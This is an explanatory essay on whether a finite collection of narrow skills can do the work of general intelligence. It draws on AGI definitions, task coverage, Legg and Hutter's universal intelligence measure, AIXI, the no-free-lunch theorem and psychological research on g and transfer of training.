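# Can a finite set of narrow skills stand in for general intelligence?

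## What is being claimed when narrow skills are said to be enough?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. Researchers disagree about what the term should require, including whether such a system has to be general at all. Some people hold that a system with enough separate skills would handle nearly everything anyone asked of it, so whether it was also "general" would make no practical difference. Their opponents answer that a collection of skills leaves out the ability to learn new tasks as they arise, which is what makes people useful.

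Comparing a chess program, a current AI model and a new employee helps explain the disagreement. The chess program beats every living player but can do nothing else. The AI model can do far more. In late 2026, thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. Such models write software, translate, summarise contracts and work through mathematics without being rebuilt between requests. The new employee starts out worse than the model at most of these tasks. After six months, though, she has learned which customers pay late, which of her manager's instructions to take literally and how the firm likes its letters, and she does work she could not have done on her first day.

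Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, describes that gap from experience. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. He rated the models about five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, but was more bothered that they didn't get better with practice. If he rewrote a bad paragraph himself, the model's next suggestion improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next pupil, who then has to play from the notes alone.

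That is one user's report from June 2025, and the models have improved a good deal since, but the complaint persists. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the models that firms use as unable to learn continuously, so staff must guide them repeatedly, like new recruits. The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, which is a reason for some caution. Mark Girolami, one of the start-up's founders, attributes the problem mainly to how people design and deploy the systems, and not necessarily to a limit of the architecture.

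### Four terms

A *narrow skill*, such as the chess program's, is the ability to do one kind of task well, without necessarily being able to do any other kind. *Strict generality* is the opposite extreme, good performance over every computable task or environment, which some researchers call universal intelligence. *Approximate generality* is good performance over most of the tasks that actually come up, however it is achieved. *Human flexibility* is people's ability to become competent at an unfamiliar task with little instruction or practice.

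People easily confuse these claims. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. But Hassabis called a system general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His definition leaves out the limit on practice that is part of human flexibility, so an employer could not use it to judge how long a system would take to learn a job.

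The words "by whatever means" in the definition of approximate generality also matter. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a big enough look-up table could answer anything a person typed at it, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Someone who thinks that narrow skills are enough can grant him this. The claim is about getting the work done, and a table that got it done would serve. (Maudlin's imaginary table has an entry for every question. Any table that people could build would have gaps, and whether the gaps matter is most of what the two sides are arguing about.)

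### Doing a task and learning to do it

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many definitions of AGI by whether they require a system to do tasks without further learning or to be able to learn them. The definitions also differ in scope. Some cover any task at all, some cover anything humans can do, and some cover only the important part of what humans can do.

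In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (over how wide a range). Goldfeder and colleagues put that scheme on the "doing" side. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious deficits including long-term memory storage, which an employee relies on to get better at her job.

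Goldfeder and colleagues object to scorecards in general. The space of possible skills has no practical end, they argue, so testers who go through it item by item will never finish, and would do better to measure how fast a system acquires a new skill. (François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, rests on a similar idea.)

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues instead that current models already have general intelligence, and that slow learning does not count against them because a chess master who took ten years to get there is as good as one who took a single year. This seems plainly right for a fixed task, since someone who wants chess played well has no reason to ask how long the training took. But suppose that person now wants Go played well instead. The quick learner will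 probably be useful years before the slow one, and during those years the two will differ in what they can do as well as in how they learn. How much learning speed should count therefore depends on how often the tasks change.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus respond to the *Nature* comment by arguing that success on many well-known tasks is poor evidence of flexibility or of transfer (doing better at one task because of what one learned on another). Their argument is about whether today's models are generally intelligent. Someone could accept it entirely and still think the models' skills will be enough for most purposes.

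### Task distribution and coverage

To say that skills are "enough" one needs a list of the tasks a system may meet, with how often each comes up. This is the *task distribution*. *Coverage* is the share of tasks met, weighted by frequency, that the system can do. Here is an invented distribution for an assistant in a small firm's office:

| Kind of task | Requests per 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Answer routine email | 25 |
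| 2. Summarise a document | 18 |
| 3. Schedule a meeting | 15 |
| 4. Fill in an expense form | 12 |
| 5. Draft a letter | 10 |
| 6. Find a figure in a spreadsheet | 8 |
| 7. Translate a message | 5 |
| 8. Settle a disputed invoice | 4 |
| 9. Rebook a trip that has gone wrong | 2 |
| 10. Prepare a filing for a regulator | 1 |

A system that can do the first seven kinds of task can do 70% of the kinds but has 93% coverage, while a system that can do everything except routine email can do 90% of the kinds but has only 75% coverage. Coverage depends mostly on how heavily each kind is weighted, so a modest set of skills can look very good.

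Suppose two assistants, X and Y, can each do only the first seven of the ten tasks. X follows a stored procedure for each. Y can also carry out a new procedure from a page of instructions, provided it is about as hard as the ones Y knows, but the last three tasks are harder than that. Both assistants have 93% coverage, and testing them on the ten tasks would not distinguish them. Then the firm begins to export, and every parcel needs a customs declaration. This eleventh task makes up 10% of requests, and the other ten tasks shrink proportionally to 90%. X's coverage falls to 0.9 × 93%, or about 84%. Y reads the customs guidance and can do the new task, so its coverage is about 94%.

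*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) formalizes this kind of measure. In it, f(t) is a model's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. The paper defines the model's generality as its expected performance, E[f(t)], for t drawn from Q. Coverage is the special case in which f(t) is either 0 or 1.

They also show why the average alone is not enough. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and we should not treat them as equivalent. They propose plotting success against difficulty and looking at the shape of the curve. A model that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything above it counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered across all levels. This helps an employer guess which jobs are safe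 to hand over. But it would not have distinguished X from Y, because their curves on the ten tasks are identical.

Dhar and colleagues give their own example of unlisted tasks. One engineer builds a robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. Another optimises a robot for handball, badminton and polo together, and it can play all three. This is a thought experiment, so the results are stipulated, and the second engineer had polo on the list from the start. I think the example illustrates well how a system can fail when its list of tasks is wrong, but gives no evidence that training on a broad list prepares a system for a sport that isn't on it.

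### The subtraction test

*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, an essay that grew out of a BlueDot Impact course on AGI strategy, makes the case against generality most directly. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good apart from its rewards, and the essay's author makes the same demand about generality. AI companies want AGI for things such as mathematical reasoning, long projects, automated research and paid work. The author asks whether we would lose anything of value if we could have everything they want without generality, perhaps in separate narrow models.

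The author suspects that narrow skills are enough. The essay treats the usual arguments for generality as arguments for adaptability, transfer, or solving many problems, and counts each of these as one more capability or set of capabilities.

That last step matters because translating a contract is a task, whereas adaptability is a way of learning tasks that are missing from the list. If the list includes adaptability, the subtraction removes nothing of value, but the list is no longer made up only of narrow skills, since having a narrow skill doesn't guarantee ability at other kinds of task. Without adaptability, the loss appears the first time someone needs an unlisted task done, such as a customs declaration. The test does show how little anyone values generality for its own sake, but it can't settle whether a list without adaptability would be enough.

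The claim that narrow skills are enough also leaves out cost. A single system can share what it learns across subjects, so it might cost less than a thousand separate ones. The essay's author doubts this, because frontier models are expensive to train and run, and because training on one task can damage performance on another. Comparing costs doesn't settle whether the separate models could do the work.

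The obvious objection to the test is that we do not know what skills we will need. A list that someone draws up today covers today's problems, and generality is insurance against the rest. The author answers that this is again an argument for adaptability, which is not the same as generality, since bacteria are the most adaptable organisms we know but not the most general. The example is slightly odd because bacteria adapt largely as populations, over generations, while a single bacterium learns very little. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that keeps training new narrow models as needs arise, which might well work if the company were fast enough. But the objection still holds, because a fixed list of skills lacks the ability to handle new problems, whether we call that ability generality or adaptability.

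### A thousand skills against a hundred

The same essay compares a system that has 1,000 capabilities with no transfer between them to one that has 100 capabilities, each of which extends to slightly unfamiliar domains. The author thinks the choice between them depends on whether the second system can chain its extensions, using a familiar domain to master a neighbouring one and then using that neighbour to reach something further off.

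Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 skills opens up three neighbours, with no overlaps. After one step the smaller system can do 400 things, and if the chain stops there, it stays well behind the larger one. If the 300 new skills each open up three more, the total is 1,300 and the smaller system overtakes the larger. Reliability matters too. If each step works nine times in ten, and each later step needs all the earlier ones, a chain of seven steps succeeds a little less than half the time.

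If chains hold, the author concludes, generality is something powerful in its own right. If they break early, the 1,000 separate skills may be the better choice, and we wanted sufficient breadth all along. That seems right but incomplete, because the number of skills is a poor guide to either system's value. Coverage depends on which tasks people ask for, so a hundred common skills may provide nearly all of it, while a thousand that nobody asks for provide none. The comparison also changes with time, because the coverage of the 1,000-skill system can only fall as new kinds of task appear, unless someone adds skills to it.

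### Three strengths of the claim

"Narrow skills are enough" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The weak form of the claim is that a collection of skills is enough for most tasks. The office assistant with 93% coverage meets that standard. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something close to this claim when they argue that an AI need not be general to be extremely useful, since in their view humans are not general either.

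The middle form of the claim is that a collection of narrow skills is enough to do whole jobs. Patel quotes Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who said we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stalled and the models lacked general intelligence, because the tasks are valuable enough and data on them is easy enough to collect. Patel disagrees. He thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped, because models could do many subtasks passably but could not build up the context that an employee has. Neither man supports his forecast with a measurement.

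Bricken speaks of tasks and Patel of employment, and the difference is easy to underestimate. Suppose the invented office gets twenty independent requests a week. An assistant with 93% coverage has a 0.93^20, or about 23%, chance of being able to do all of them. In most weeks, somebody else has to step in. If that takes only an hour, the firm has saved a great deal of labour, but it has not handed over the whole job.

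The strong form of the claim is that a system with a finite set of narrow skills would be no different from a person in practice. The list of tasks is open, and the system must also keep up with someone who learns. High coverage of last year's tasks does little to support this claim. A kind of task that ordinary people pick up in a week but the system cannot learn at all counts against it. A defender could reply that such tasks are too rare to matter, but would then need to know how rare they are.

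## Can anything be general in the strict mathematical sense?

The strictest sense of "general" has an exact definition, and no computer program can meet it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, found that many concerned achieving goals in situations that nobody could fully anticipate, and turned that idea into a formula that applies to machines as well as people.

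### Scoring an agent on every computable environment

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It sees the coins and gets a reward of 1 if it guessed right and 0 if it didn't. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but if they are badly biased, a good agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

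The agent's overall score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe. An environment may be random, provided that a program can compute the probabilities. Its rewards may never add up to more than 1.
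- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.
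- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

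A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works:

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 1 |

The generalist scores about 0.20 and the specialist about 0.03, even though the specialist is perfect at C. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a real example of such a specialist. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

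Better learners score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. An agent that remembers its last move can learn to alternate between up and down when only alternation is rewarded. One that looks two steps ahead will climb a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down brings a large one. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score so high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is set up to process information from human senses.

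*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting the environments this way. The choice of weights matters because it largely determines how intelligent a system is rated. If chess had enough weight, Deep Blue would be rated highly intelligent.

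### AIXI and why no computer can run it

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg published the measure. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment μ its weight of 2^(−K(μ)). As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that make them more likely. Before each move, it calculates the expected total reward of every available action, across all the environments and every future that might follow, and takes the action with the highest total.

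No computer can do this. One obstacle is computing K. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Even if K were known, there would be far too many possible futures to consider.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a deeper proof that AIXI is not computable. Suppose AIXI were a computer program. Then an environment could run a copy of it to predict its next action, and give no reward as long as AIXI acts as predicted. Once AIXI deviates, the environment gives full reward forever. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some weight, w. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its expected reward from continuing as before approaches zero and eventually falls below w. The expected reward from deviating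 is at least w, so AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the copy predicted its actions correctly.

The same trap works on any deterministic agent that is a program, though for an ordinary agent it produces no contradiction. The agent just keeps getting no reward in an environment where one different move would have earned the maximum. So every such agent fails completely in some computable environment, and further training on other environments doesn't remove the problem, because the improved agent has a trap of its own. This is the simplest reason that no finite system is general in the strict sense.

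Approximation helps only to a limited extent. Leike and Hutter show that a suitably defined AIXI has a version that stays within any chosen margin of the best reward and can be computed in the limit. "In the limit" means that a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on a good one, but no one can tell when it has settled. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains the same result for a broad class of weightings. Υ can also be computed only in the limit, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from such a quantity is not straightforward.

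Legg and Hutter did not think that this counted against the definition. They compared it with the definition of a random sequence. Nobody can fully test for randomness either, since a sequence may always contain a pattern that the tests missed. That seems a fair defence of Υ as an ideal, but it helps less if someone wants to know whether a system on sale is general.

### The ranking depends on the reference machine

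K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ on a particular reference machine, and another machine may need a longer or shorter one. The difference is at most the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other, which is fixed for any two machines. For plain prediction, a bad choice of machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes.

An agent that acts may never recover from a single mistake. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores almost 0, while any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. They also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference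 machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI's own behaviour can go wrong in the same way. With what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, AIXI starts out strongly expecting that any departure from a fixed routine will lead to zero reward for ever. As long as the routine's expected reward does not become very low, AIXI keeps to it and never discovers that this expectation is false.

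Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Requiring that the machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short program doesn't rule out the bad cases. For a dogmatic machine that holds AIXI to its routine until expected reward drops to one part in a thousand, the imitation takes at most 10 bits. The requirement also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary. Legg and Hutter had warned in 2007 that this choice could reorder agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machine was simple. The later theorems show that the mathematics alone doesn't provide a neutral ranking, though they don't show that switching between two sensible machines would greatly change how, say, a person and Deep Blue compare.

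### No free lunch

Treating all tasks alike doesn't avoid the problem, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues state it as the claim that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. A small example shows why.

Suppose a post room handles three parcels, of 1 kg, 2 kg and 3 kg, and each either needs a surcharge or does not. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees that the 1 kg parcel needs no surcharge and the 2 kg parcel does. Two of the eight rules are left:

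| Rule | 1 kg | 2 kg | 3 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavier parcels pay | no | yes | yes |
| Only the middle parcel pays | no | yes | no |

Whether a learner predicts "yes" or "no" for the third parcel, it is right under one of these rules and wrong under the other. The same holds whichever two labels the learner sees, so if all eight rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time. More data doesn't help. With 20 parcels there are 1,048,576 rules, and the two that still fit after 19 labels disagree about the twentieth parcel.

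The result assumes that every rule is equally likely, but post offices don't set prices that way. In four of the eight rules, a parcel always pays the charge if a lighter one does. Suppose those four split 90% of the probability evenly and the other four split the remaining 10% evenly. After the same two labels, "heavier parcels pay" is nine times as likely as the alternative, so the learner that expects prices to rise with weight is right 90% of the time and its opposite is right 10% of the time. If all eight rules were equally likely, the two learners would be equally accurate on average.

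The assumption routinely fails in the real world. Nearby days have similar weather, and a word usually keeps its meaning from one page to the next. A learner that expects such regularities does better than chance, though it would do worse than chance in a world where they were reversed. The theorem therefore rules out a best learner for all possible problems, but it doesn't rule out a learner that is good at most of the problems people have. It also doesn't refute AIXI, because Υ gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

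### How close can a finite set come?

The unequal weights also let us state exactly how far approximate generality falls short of strict generality. The derivation below is original to this report, not a published theorem, but each step is elementary.

1. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) add up to at most 1. (The reference machine accepts only programs that never begin with another complete program, and for any such collection the sum of 2^(−length) cannot exceed 1.)
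2. Pick any small number ε. Take the environments in order, heaviest first, until those left over weigh less than ε in total. Because the whole sum is finite, this takes only finitely many environments. Call them S.
3. Take the agent that does best on S, and compare it with any other agent, AIXI included. On S the other agent can't do better. Outside S it can gain less than ε, because no environment pays more than 1 in total. The best agent for S is therefore within ε of the highest score possible. (If no agent is exactly best on S, one that comes close enough will do.)

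If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments would make up all but 1/1024 of the total weight. An agent built for those ten could ignore the infinitely many others and lose less than a thousandth of a point.

No program can find the right set for every ε it receives, which limits how far this result supports finite sets of skills. Any environment outside S weighs less than ε, so its complexity is above log2(1/ε). S must therefore contain every environment of complexity up to log2(1/ε), which is 19 bits for an ε of one in a million.

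Suppose some program could take a number n and print a suitable S for ε = 2^(−n). A slightly longer program could run it, go through a standard numbered list of environments, and stop at the first one missing from S. That environment must have a complexity above n. But the longer program describes it, and that program's length is only a fixed amount plus the few bits needed to write n. If the fixed part were 10,000 bits and n were a million, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would describe something that no program of a million bits or fewer can describe. So the supposed program can't exist. A general method for checking proposed sets can't exist either, because a program could use it to find a suitable S by testing sets one after another until one passed.

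The closest published result is Leike and Hutter's theorem that, for any agent, some computable agent scores within ε of it. Their proof cuts off time steps, whereas the derivation above cuts off environments. Later rewards count for less in their version, so a finite table of AIXI's moves for the first k steps captures nearly all of the score. Both methods show that a finite object can come as close as one likes to a given agent's score.

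Leike and Hutter's paper on computability contains a counterpart to the negative half. They point out that for any one fixed lifetime the best policy is finite, so a program could contain it. The difficulty is producing it for every lifetime. For one specially built reference machine, they prove that even a policy within 1/9 of the best after every possible history would solve problems that no algorithm can solve. The derivation above is weaker because it shows only that nobody can list the set S in general, and someone might find a high-scoring agent without listing S. Neither argument settles whether an algorithm can find a high-scoring agent for ordinary reference machines, or one that needs a good score only from the start.

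A high Υ also does not guarantee skill at the tasks people need help with, because the weights favour short programs. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits (an invented but plausible figure). Its weight is then 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^301. An agent could be within a trillionth of the highest possible Υ and still be hopeless at chess, bookkeeping, driving or anything else with a description that long. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly observes that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because a system that starts with knowledge of Earth does better on Earth.

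The first half of the derivation, however, doesn't depend on Occam's razor. It works for any weights with a finite total, including how often each kind of task comes up in an office. So for any fixed task distribution, some finite set of skills has coverage as close to 100% as one likes. That set could have fifty members or fifty billion, depending on how rare the rare tasks are. The proof doesn't apply to a distribution that changes.

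### Is a human being general?

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed partly about which of these ideals a person should have to meet. The Decoder reports that LeCun called human generality an illusion and gave chess as one example, since people can't hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory to play well by a computer's standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747. He accepted the no-free-lunch argument that any practical, finite system must specialise to some extent. But he held that brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines, and so pass his own test of being able in theory to learn anything computable.

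A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it could carry out any program. A patient person with a rule book and endless paper is Turing-complete, and could even run a chess engine by hand. But if the engine examined 100 million positions a second and the person managed one a minute, reproducing one second of the engine's search would take the person about 190 years. Hassabis is therefore right that a person could carry out any program in principle, though LeCun is right that the engine would win the game.

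Carrying out any program is also different from learning any task. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and data. Some predictors can learn individual sequences far more complex than themselves, but a predictor that can learn all sequences up to some high level of complexity must itself be very complex. So neither brains nor AI models are "capable of learning anything computable" if that means one fixed learner could pick up any computable pattern just by watching. The claim is defensible if the data may include instructions, since a Turing-complete system that obeys instructions can follow any program it receives. Hassabis's remark is compatible with that reading, but then whoever writes the instructions must work out much of how to do the task.

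Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026. They deny confusing general with universal intelligence, and say that people have neither. They argue that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their account, we feel general because we cannot see what we are missing.

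The counting is correct. Take a form with 40 yes/no boxes and a rule that accepts or rejects each completed form. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to complete the form, and so 2^(2^40) possible rules. A memory of a trillion bits could distinguish only a vanishing fraction of them. But nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of accepted and rejected forms, which have no practical use. Counting every rule equally makes the same assumption as the no-free-lunch theorem, and by that standard any finite system is specialised, however useful it is. The count therefore refutes the claim that people are universal, but it doesn't reveal much about how they cope with the tasks they meet.

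The same paper argues that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have none left for each. This holds when the tasks have nothing in common, and the paper cites cases in which training one model on several tasks made it worse at some of them. But it doesn't hold when one procedure works for many tasks. A child who has learned long addition can add infinitely many pairs of numbers without having divided her effort among them.

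### What Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead

In place of AGI they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge it, too, by how fast it learns. They expect specialised parts to give the best results, and cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a case where concentrating on one problem worked well. They doubt that one system would be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. They favour self-supervised learning (training a system to predict parts of its data from other parts) and world models, which let a system simulate the results of an action before taking it.

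Their position in the dispute over narrow skills is unusual. They think that generality is a myth and specialists do better, yet they define the system they want by its ability to learn new things, which a fixed list of skills lacks. An assistant that could do a thousand office tasks but couldn't learn anything new would fail their test.

The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues still requires weighting the tasks. A system may learn new games in minutes and new languages in months, so its "speed" depends on which tasks the examiner picks and how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with utility, but acknowledge that they have not defined utility. Until someone does, two examiners could measure the same system and disagree about how adaptable it is.

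### Generality up to a level of difficulty

AI-evaluation researchers have also proposed a measure that does not use infinite sets of tasks. It starts from a plot of success against difficulty, the kind of curve Dhar and colleagues recommend, and summarizes it in two numbers. One is the level of difficulty the agent can reach, and the other is how evenly it succeeds up to that level.

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h at which the agent succeeds. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ(h). Let M be the area under h × ψ(h), which is larger when the successes lie at high difficulty. The *spread* of the agent is √(2M − Ψ²), and its *generality* is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that succeeds at everything up to some level and at nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. Here are four invented agents on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

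| Agent | Where it succeeds | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Inverted | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Modest | Everything up to 2, nothing above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

The first three agents have the same capability and differ only in generality. The modest agent is as general as the even one but much less capable, a combination that a single score for "general intelligence" tends to hide. Comparing these agents with Υ would require an infinite sum, whereas this measure needs only a finite set of tasks and a difficulty scale.

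The difficulty scale is also the weak point. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, while picking a sock out of a laundry basket is easy for a person and hard for a machine. If the examiner rates difficulty by human effort, a machine's abilities will probably look uneven. If the scale is based on computing steps, the person's could look uneven instead. Changing the scale can therefore change an agent's generality even if its abilities stay the same, much as changing the reference machine can change its Υ.

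On familiar tasks, this measure still doesn't distinguish between the office assistants X and Y. The remedy is to make learning the task and to raise the difficulty by giving less instruction each time. Y would then succeed up to some level of difficulty, while X would fail even with a full page of instructions.

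## Are people general, or do they have many narrow skills?

Strict generality is out of reach, so people are the usual standard. No one expects the new employee, who can learn to fill in a customs declaration, to be able to learn every computable task. But LeCun and his co-authors call human skill specialised, and psychologists have argued about a version of that claim for more than a century. If a person is a large collection of narrow skills, a machine with a large collection of them might be able to do the same work. But if people rely on some common ability, a machine without it might fall short no matter how many skills it had.

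### Specialised mechanisms

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), took this as evidence that part of vision has no access to what the viewer knows. He called such a part a module. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and can't use information from the rest of the mind. Fodor thought that perception and the decoding of speech were modular but that reasoning was not, because any fact might turn out to be relevant. A detective trying to work out who is lying, for example, may need to know about tides or train timetables.

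Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning, a view known as massive modularity. They argued that our ancestors faced separate problems as they evolved, and that a good rule for choosing food is useless for choosing a mate. They also argued that a learner with no built-in specialized skills would have too many possibilities to search through.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. Cosmides (1989) instead used rules about benefits that people have to earn, such as "if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face". Around three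 quarters then picked the right cards, which were those for the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism for catching cheats.

The result shows that people reason better about some subjects than others, but it is weaker evidence for a module that detects cheating. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) got high success rates on rules unrelated to cheating by making it easy to think of the case that would break the rule. Fodor himself attacked massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He pointed out that if there is a module for social exchanges, something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange, and whatever does that has to look at situations of every kind. A machine with a collection of narrow skills has the same problem, since something has to choose which skill to use.

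### A common ability

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. The pattern has held up across many tests and cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that the average correlation between tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together exactly. The general factor, a single weighted total of the scores, accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that *g* predicts job performance and education, and that independently built sets of tests yield almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95.

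Many separate abilities could produce the same numbers, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916, so this is weaker evidence for one underlying ability than it seems. In a simple version of his argument, the mind has 100 small, independent skills and no general ability, and each test draws on a random 50 of the skills. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the general factor accounts for 55% of the differences in scores. Both figures are close to those for real people.

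Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her learn more words. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes research on mutualism by Rogier Kievit, who says the meaning of g is "still very much up for debate". Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, which is a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause the pattern. According to both Thomson's theory and mutualism, the pattern exists without any such capacity.

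Correlations between people can also reveal only so much. Separate abilities can correlate, just as expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes. An ability that everyone has to the same degree would not show up in the correlations, however important it was. Nearly every child learns to speak, so the capacity for language could be central to human flexibility and still contribute little to g.

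### Does practice at one skill improve another?

Experiments can test this more directly than correlations can, by training people on one task and measuring them on another. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth did this in 1901, partly because teachers often defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the mind in general. A handful of people practised judging the areas of paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres until they became much more accurate. According to Thorndike's later summary, they improved 44% as much on other shapes of the same size and 30% as much on bigger rectangles. Practice at judging lengths of about an inch did not improve judgments of lengths of 6 to 12 inches. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share particular elements.

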